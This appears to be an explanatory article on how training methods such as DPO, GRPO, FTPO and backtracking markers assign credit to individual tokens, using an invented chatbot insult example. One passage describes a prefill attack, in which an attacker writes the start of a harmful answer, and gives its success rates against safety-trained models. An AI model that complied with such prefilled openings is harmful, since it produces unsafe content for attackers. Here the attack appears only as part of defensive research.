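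This selection helps only if the violation probability varies between texts. If it is 60 per cent everywhere, it is also 60 per cent in the training examples. The break-even also rises as the first token becomes more probable, and Paech notes that the rejected token is usually the most probable one by a large margin. By the earlier formula, a first token with probability 0.9 would have to lead to the unwanted phrase 92 per cent of the time to break even. Paech and colleagues don't report how often their rejected tokens led to a listed phrase, so it isn't clear how many reach the break-even.

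Acceptable phrases with the same opening still lose probability in these texts. FTPO trains nothing after "piece". If "crap" therefore still follows "piece of" 60 per cent of the time, making the insult a tenth as common requires cutting the probability of "piece" from 0.10 to 0.01. "Piece of art" and "piece of history" also become a tenth as common, together falling from 4 to 0.4 per cent of sentences. The sampler would not have changed either phrase. The training examples come only from cases where the sampler intervened, so they include none where "piece" was acceptable.

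The diversity scores show that FTPO doesn't shrink the vocabulary much overall, but they don't measure changes in particular phrases. Losing a few hundred uses of "piece of art" would barely affect them.

### When the first token is "the"

A later use of the method clearly shows the problem with harmless first tokens. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, which Paech wrote in July 2026, deals with models that repeat a passage until they run out of space. The training rejects the first token of the first repeat. In 20,000 examples from an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, the most common rejected token was "the", at 11 per cent, followed by "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But".

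All of these words have legitimate uses. "Wait", for example, can introduce a useful check in a long calculation, and reducing the probability of such tokens too far made the models reason worse. Liquid AI therefore limited how often the same token could appear in the training set. It also stopped training when the alternatives beat the rejected token in 35 per cent of cases, much earlier than the original Antislop experiments, which aimed for 85 per cent.

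With these precautions, the share of answers with loops fell from 10.2 to 1.4 per cent, and test scores rose because the model reached an answer more often. In Qwen3.5-4B, loops fell from 22.9 to 1 per cent when the model always chose the most likely token. Longer training often created new loops. So a developer can train against a harmless first token, provided the training lowers its probability only slightly and only in the right places. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a short training stage that uses the same method against loops.

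Both forms of Antislop require access that a small team may not have. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), FTPO needs the model's weights and a new round of training for every version, and the sampler needs the token probabilities.

### Teaching a model to take text back

Another approach trains the model to backtrack on its own. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave a model a reset marker. When the model writes the marker, the service discards everything before it and shows the user the rest.

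For training, they took prompts with one safe and one unsafe answer, and used a classifier to find an opening of the unsafe answer that was already unsafe. The model then learned to continue from this opening with the marker and the safe answer. The loss was

loss = −log p(marker + safe answer | prompt + unsafe opening) − log p(safe answer | prompt)

The unsafe opening appears only as context, as with loss masking, so the model learns neither to write it nor to avoid it. A second stage used DPO on pairs in which one version retracts the unsafe opening and the other continues it. Both versions begin with the same tokens, which cancel out when DPO compares them. Neither stage requires a person or program to decide whether "piece" is a bad word.

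The tests used 1,033 prompts that ask for harmful content. Retraction lowered the share of unsafe answers from 5.2 to 1.5 per cent for Llama-3-8B, and from 10.8 to 6.1 per cent for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. It helped most when an attacker wrote the beginning of the answer, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that". This attack succeeded on 85 per cent of attempts against the ordinary Llama model and 2.6 per cent against the one that could retract. Other attacks still worked on 16 to 37 per cent of prompts.

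Llama retracted something in half of its answers to the test prompts, although the model without the marker answered only about 5 per cent of them unsafely. Many of these retractions were probably unnecessary. In one published example, the user asks for a violent manifesto and the model writes "Sure," and then the marker. "Sure" is harmless, so the model seems to have learned to predict unsafe text as well as to recognise it. On the test prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word that wasn't later retracted. In ordinary conversations, the models almost never retracted anything.

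Starting again makes sense when the model should refuse a request, but it discards useful text when a long reply contains only one rude phrase. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the offending part. After "This phone is a piece of crap", the model would write a backtrack marker, repeat "piece of crap" to show what it is withdrawing, and then write a second marker and a replacement such as "disappointment". It could then continue with a polite request for a refund. Different markers for different policies let a developer turn some corrections down or off.

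The training data consisted of 128,000 artificial question-and-answer pairs, in which Gemma 2 27B wrote both the harmful parts and their replacements. In the tests, an attacker wrote the start of a toxic passage and the model continued it. Ordinary chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters continued it unsafely in 52 to 69 per cent of 100 cases, and the retrained models did so in 6 to 9 per cent. The shop would want to know how often a model would catch an insult that it had started itself, which these tests don't measure.

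Retraction doesn't affect "piece of art" because nothing in the training makes "piece" less likely. The chatbot can still start the insult as often as before, so retraction works only if the chatbot notices what it has written. Zhang and colleagues expect noticing to be harder for false statements and faulty reasoning than for unsafe text, which is often easy to recognise once written.

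## What does a model learn from a verdict on the whole text?

A reviewer may report only that "This phone is a piece of art" is a better answer than "This phone is a piece of crap". Training has to turn that verdict into changes in the probabilities of single tokens, and it may or may not lower the probability of "piece" in the worse answer.

### How DPO compares two answers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. The older method trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to get high scores from it. DPO needs only preference pairs, the language model and a frozen copy of the language model from before DPO training.

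For each pair, the training program computes a margin:

M = β × [ log ( p(better) / p_old(better) ) − log ( p(worse) / p_old(worse) ) ]

Here p is the probability of a whole answer, p_old is its probability under the frozen copy, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move away from the copy. The loss is

loss = −log σ(M), where σ(M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−M))

The margin starts at zero, and the loss falls as the better answer gains on the worse one.

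The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. As *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes out, the margin is therefore also a sum, with a positive term for each token of the better answer and a negative term for each token of the worse one. The rest is simple algebra. The two sentences about the phone begin with the same six words, and each of these words follows the same prefix in both sentences. Its two terms are equal and cancel, which leaves

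M = β × [ log ( p("art") / p_old("art") ) − log ( p("crap") / p_old("crap") ) ]

with both probabilities taken after "piece of". The pair therefore teaches only the last word.

If the better answer is "This phone is a disappointment", only the first four words cancel, so the margin contains a negative term for "piece". The table shows how hard each pair pushes on the words' scores at the start of training, assuming training can move the scores freely. The pushes are given as multiples of β × σ(−M) and use the invented probabilities from before (0.10 for "piece"; 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "crap", "art" and "history").

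| Better answer | "piece" | "of" | "crap" | "art" | "history" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This phone is a piece of art" | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| "This phone is a disappointment" | −1 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

With the second pair, "piece" gets two and a half times as much blame as "crap". A reviewer who compares whole answers has no reason to think about this, because both pairs record the same dislike of the insult.

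Training on the first pair doesn't lead to the exact correction either. Suppose training continues until the insult is a tenth as common as before. "Piece" stays at 0.10, and after "piece of" the probability of "art" rises from 0.3 to 0.89. "History" falls from 0.1 to 0.05, although nobody objected to it, because its score stays the same while the score of "art" rises. The exact correction would have raised "history" to 0.25.

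In DPO, identical words don't cancel if they come after the first difference between the two answers. If one answer continues "piece of engineering and I want a refund" and the other "piece of crap and I want a refund", the refund request follows a different prefix in each. DPO makes the request more likely after "engineering" and less likely after "crap". The second change matters little if the chatbot stops writing the insult.

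### Pairs made by editing

A developer can use the cancellation by editing an unwanted answer as little as possible. The first changed word then works like a token-level label, and the edit also supplies a replacement. Changing only "crap" labels that word, which follows the prefix rule, but rewriting the sentence from "piece" onwards labels "piece" instead.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested edited pairs, each made up of an answer and its revision, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. For comparison, they built pairs of the model's own answers, with GPT-4 Turbo choosing the better one, and pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer from scratch.

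They trained with DPO and with a loss of their own called APO-zero, which explicitly raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, that each combination reached on a test of difficult questions:

| How the better answer was made | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revised the model's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 |
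| GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of the model's answers | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The first and last rows are the fairest comparison because the same stronger model wrote the better answer in both. Revising beat rewriting with either loss. But with plain DPO, ordinary pairs of the model's own answers did better than revised ones. On a later version of the test, the two were about equal under DPO, and revision was only slightly ahead under APO-zero.

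The revisions were also large. A revised answer differed from the original by 1,108 characters on average, only 12 per cent less than the difference between two separate answers by the same model. So the experiment provides little evidence about pairs that differ in a single phrase.

*TD-DPO* (2026), a method for making a dialogue system less flattering, automatically compares the two answers and gives the edited parts more weight in the loss. It reports better results than the methods it was compared with. But it changes the weights only in the worse answer, so the terms for words that appear in both answers no longer cancel exactly. If "piece" has full weight in the better answer and half weight in the worse one, half of its positive term remains, and training makes "piece" more likely.

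### When the better answer becomes less likely

DPO rewards a wider gap between the two answers, and the gap can widen while both lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it happens even when each answer is a single token. They used DPO on a single prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with, to make models prefer one reply to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

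A model's token scores are linked. The model computes each token's score from two lists of numbers, one for the token and one for the current prefix, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Changing the prefix's list therefore changes every token's score, including the score of "Yes", which would stay the same if training could change each score independently.

A small invented example shows how this can favour the opposite word. Suppose the lists are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, −1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", and training changes only the prefix's list. DPO moves that list in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 2). A step of (1, 2) changes the score of "Never" by −3 − 2 = −5, that of "No" by −2 + 2 = 0, and that of "Yes" by 2 + 2 = 4. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most, because the subtraction removes most of what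 "No" and "Never" have in common, which is that both are negative.

Displacement is often harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings such as "yes".

The effect was more serious when Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. The model wrote two answers to each request, and a refusal counted as better than a harmful answer. For over 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a program ranked one above the other. After DPO, the model refused 33.4 per cent of requests, down from 74.4 per cent. In Gemma-2B-IT, the refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

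Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall. The researchers measured similarity from the model's internal activations, and highly similar pairs lost the most probability. The number of edited characters did not predict the loss, so a small edit is not harmful in itself. An edited pair can still cause harm if the model represents both versions in nearly the same way. Cancelling the shared words doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the same kind of choice between two tokens as "No" and "Never".

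### Right steps in wrong answers

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raises the same difficulty over much longer texts. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several solutions to a problem and gives each a reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer. The "advantage" of a solution is

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

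Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that every token in a solution gets the same advantage. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) points out that if a solution goes wrong only near the end, the correct steps before the error get the same penalty as everything after it.

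With enough samples this is less unfair than it sounds. Suppose the shop gives each sentence that begins "This phone is a" a reward of 1, or 0 if it contains the insult. The average is 0.94, so an acceptable sentence scores 0.06 above average and an insult 0.94 below. (The division by the standard deviation scales everything equally and can be left out.) Averaged over many sentences, the words get:

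- "This phone is a": 0.94 × 0.06 − 0.06 × 0.94 = 0
- "piece": 0.4 × 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.94 = −0.54
- "crap": −0.94
- "art": +0.06

Words that all the sentences share cancel out, as in DPO. "Piece" gets −0.54 because it lowers the chance of an acceptable sentence by that amount, from 0.94 to 0.40. "Of" also gets −0.54, but the penalty doesn't change its score because it is certain to follow "piece".

A group of solutions is usually small, though. With eight sentences per group, about three quarters of the groups with an insult would contain no "piece of art" or "piece of history", so training would penalise every "piece" in them. These errors average out only over many groups.

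Two solutions to a mathematics problem also rarely share a long opening. They may contain the same correct step in different words, or after different earlier steps, so the reward and penalty for that step don't cancel exactly. In an example from *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), a right and a wrong solution both reach the correct intermediate result "20", but training on the wrong solution still lowers that result's probability. *TTPO* (2026) notes that rewards for right solutions normally offset such penalties. Its method applies GRPO only to wrong solutions, which removes this offset, so it leaves out half of their tokens to exclude those to which the model gave the highest probability.

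*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* tested whether a single GRPO update made right solutions more likely, using problems for which a model had written both right and wrong solutions. Some right solutions became hardly any more likely, and others became less likely. The problems with the smallest gains tended to have wrong solutions that were nearly correct. One of these listed the primes below 30 correctly, but left out 29 when counting the odd ones and answered 8 instead of 9.

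Sparing the tokens that the method identified as harmful to penalise raised the likelihood of correct solutions more than plain GRPO did. Sparing the same number of random tokens helped only a little, so the choice of tokens mattered.

After full training, models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters scored 0.8 to 2.4 points higher on average across five mathematics tests. This result is weaker evidence because the largest gain came mostly from a single test, where the score rose from 35 to 47.5, and the same model got worse on two of the others. Dropping all penalties lowered the average of one model with 1.5 billion parameters from 41.1 to 39.8.

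*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It finds that two kinds of wrong answer make right answers lose more probability: those that resemble the right answers, and those to which the model assigns low probability.

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to DPO. For each token of the worse answer, the method computes the change to the model that would make that token more likely. It compares this change with the one that would favour the better answer, and with the average change that would favour the better answers in the whole dataset. If the token's change points in the same direction as either, penalising the token would also push the model away from better answers, so the token gets a smaller penalty.

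When OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters was trained on about 209,000 pairs, this method scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DPO over 11 tests. The formula gives each token of the worse answer a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, where DPO gives it 1. This weakens the overall penalty, which may explain part of the gain. The method also tends to reward shared opening words, for the same reason as *TD-DPO*.

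Step-DPO, another method that Dutulescu and colleagues describe, avoids this problem. The model continues from the correct steps before the first error in a solution, once correctly and once incorrectly. Both versions share those steps, so those steps cancel out when the versions are compared. But a person or a strong model has to find the error first.

### Rewards for parts of an answer

If one verdict covers too many tokens, a developer could instead give several verdicts, each on a smaller part of the text. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in two experiments.

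The first tried to make GPT-2 large less toxic. Perspective, a program that scores text for toxicity, supplied all the rewards. In one version the model received a single reward for its whole text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence:

reward = toxicity of the text before the sentence − toxicity of the text including it

The sum of these rewards over a text differs from the single reward only by a constant, because the intermediate scores cancel. So the two versions used the same judge and gave almost the same total reward, but at different points in the text.

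| Training | Toxicity (highest of four texts, averaged) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.6 |
| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.8 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.8 |

Rewarding individual sentences reduced toxicity more and faster than rewarding the whole text, and left the text more fluent. Perspective both supplied the rewards and measured the resulting toxicity, but it did so for both versions. Even in texts of at most 48 tokens, a reward every sentence or two made a clear difference.

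The second experiment used human annotations. T5-large answered questions using given passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive parts and false or unverifiable statements, and noted whether the answer as a whole was missing information. In a separate task, they compared four answers to the same question in pairs. Each task took about 6 minutes per question, while writing a good answer takes about 15.

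The annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement, so Wu and colleagues gave rewards for whole sentences or for parts of sentences between commas. They trained three small models to predict the three kinds of error, then used those predictions as rewards to train T5-large. For comparison, they trained another version with rewards from a model that predicted the annotators' overall preferences.

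According to the automatic scores, 81.6 per cent of sentences were free of factual errors after training with the detailed rewards, compared with 78.1 per cent with the overall reward and 74.9 per cent before training. Irrelevant passages became more common with the overall reward but not with the detailed rewards. When annotators compared 200 answers from each version, they judged 90 pairs to be ties, preferred the detailed version in 61 (30.5 per cent) and preferred the overall version in 49 (24.5 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

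The detailed version also had separate rewards for three kinds of fault, with weights the researchers chose, so its advantage may not come only from the location of the marks. Overall preference was also hard to predict. The model trained to predict it picked the preferred answer 57 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, while the model that compared answers for missing information was right 71 per cent of the time.

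Both language models in this study have fewer than 1 billion parameters. Evidence from larger models also favours finer feedback, but less directly. CH-Wang and colleagues found that people preferred an 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewrites of marked spans to one trained on ordinary pairs. The gain of about one point on OLMo 3 involved no human marks, since the method spread a verdict on the whole answer over its tokens. Neither experiment repeated the comparison between one reward and many, so the size of the advantage in a current model is uncertain.

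### Predicting the verdict from each prefix

A program can also learn token scores from whole-text verdicts. In *FUDGE* (2021), Yang and Klein train a classifier on prefixes of labelled texts, and each prefix takes the label of the complete text. Suppose the training set has 100 sentences that begin "This phone is a". Ten continue with "piece", and six of those end in the insult. If s is the classifier's score for "This phone is a piece", its loss there is

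loss = −6 log s − 4 log(1 − s)

The loss is lowest when 6/s = 4/(1 − s), which gives s = 0.6. A word that appears with both good and bad endings therefore gets an intermediate score. With enough data, that score approaches the probability of a violation, as it does in streaming monitors trained on copied labels.

FUDGE uses the scores while the model generates text. It multiplies each candidate token's probability by the predicted chance that the finished text will be acceptable, then rescales the results. With a perfect classifier, this gives the exact correction, and the probability of "piece" falls from 0.10 to 0.043.

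But the classifier has to learn from the right texts. If it learned from angry reviews in which "piece of" leads to the insult nine times out of ten, it would give "piece" a 0.1 chance of an acceptable ending. The probability of "piece" would then fall to 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011, which is far too low for a chatbot that often writes "piece of art".

NADO, a 2022 method by Meng and colleagues, avoids this mismatch by training on the model's own texts. A developer supplies a rule that accepts or rejects complete texts, and a small additional model learns to predict from each prefix whether the rule will accept the complete text. An extra term in its loss penalises predictions that are inconsistent from one token to the next.

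A classifier like FUDGE's has to judge each candidate token separately. *Director* (2022), by Arora, Shuster and colleagues, adds a second output to the language model that scores all possible next tokens in one pass. This output learns from labelled texts while the model learns to write. The developer can give the scores more weight by raising them to a power. With a power of 3, a 0.4 chance of an acceptable ending becomes 0.064, and "piece" falls to 0.007. A higher power therefore suppresses harmless beginnings far more than the exact correction does.

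Zhang and Wan's *MIL-Decoding* (2023) uses multiple-instance learning, which trains a model to infer which members of a group explain the group's label, using labels only for whole groups. Here the group is a text, the members are its tokens, and the label is toxic or non-toxic.

Combining token scores into a score for the text can give a different answer from FUDGE, depending on how the scores are combined. Suppose a text counts as toxic if its worst token does. "This phone is a piece of art" is acceptable, so none of its words, including "piece" and "of", can be toxic. That leaves only "crap" to explain why "This phone is a piece of crap" is toxic. From the same verdicts, a program that predicts how the text will end gives "piece" a score of 0.6, while one that judges the text by its worst token gives it a score near zero. If the program averages the token scores instead, the score for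 "piece" can rise again.

Reinforcement learning often includes a predictor of this kind too. Wu and colleagues used an algorithm with a second network, called a value model, which estimates the reward still to come after each prefix. Each token gets credit for the change in that estimate. A perfect value model would give "piece" a penalty of 0.54, "of" none and "crap" 0.40, for the insult's total of 0.94. Even a single reward at the end can therefore penalize the right tokens. The value models Wu and colleagues used were smaller than the language models because memory was limited, and they may have predicted poorly, which would make the extra rewards for sentences more useful.

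### Searching for the decisive tokens

One can also measure the violation probability by having the model continue a prefix many times and counting the bad endings. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes such a method, pivotal token search, for problems with a checkable answer. The method is used to find tokens after which the chance of a correct solution changes sharply.

Each pivotal token becomes a preference pair for DPO. The prompt is the question plus the solution up to that point, and the two "answers" are single tokens, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. Nothing else in the solution gets a reward or a penalty. In a full solution, many tokens are less probable than the pivotal one but matter little to the result, and DPO has a strong effect on improbable tokens. According to the report, these tokens would add noise that dilutes the signal from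 the pivotal token.

Applied to the shop's chatbot, the search would find "piece", which raises the violation probability by 0.54, and "crap", which raises it by 0.40, but skip "of". It would not distinguish a harmless beginning from the insult itself, which is why Qwen's procedure for labelling unsafe answers also judges each prefix separately. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* similarly notes that in mathematics a pivotal token is often a choice that leads to a less promising approach rather than a mistake.

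The drawback is that the model has to write a lot of text. By a rough calculation, 100 continuations estimate the success probability with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so testing every prefix of a 512-token solution would take over 50,000 continuations. Phi-4's developers used a binary search, which compares the success probabilities at the two ends of a stretch of tokens. If they differ, the search splits the stretch in half and repeats the comparison on each half. If a single token is decisive, about ten prefixes and 1,000 continuations are enough.

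The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel. If the model makes a mistake that halves its chance of success and soon corrects the mistake, the chance is about the same at both ends of that stretch, so the search skips the tokens in between. The report's guarantee of a complete list holds only if the chance of success moves in nearly one direction throughout the solution.

### Faults without a phrase to mark

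Some faults are not in any particular part of a text. In the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues, annotators marked false and irrelevant passages as spans, but they could judge missing information only for the whole answer. Suppose a customer asks how to return a phone, and the chatbot explains the procedure correctly but doesn't mention that the deadline is tomorrow. Every sentence is true and polite, so a reviewer has no passage to highlight as the fault.

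When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for complete answers and kept the two for marked spans, the model's answers became shorter and left out more. When they removed the relevance reward instead, the model copied large parts of the source passages, and its answers grew from about 100 to 180 tokens.

The three rewards also worked against each other, so the researchers had to decide how much each should count. A higher weight on relevance made the answers shorter but less factual and less complete. When annotators judge the whole answer, they make this trade-off for each case. Their judgements are hard to predict, as the 57 per cent accuracy suggests, but annotators can take account of a missing deadline, which marking individual words would not reveal.
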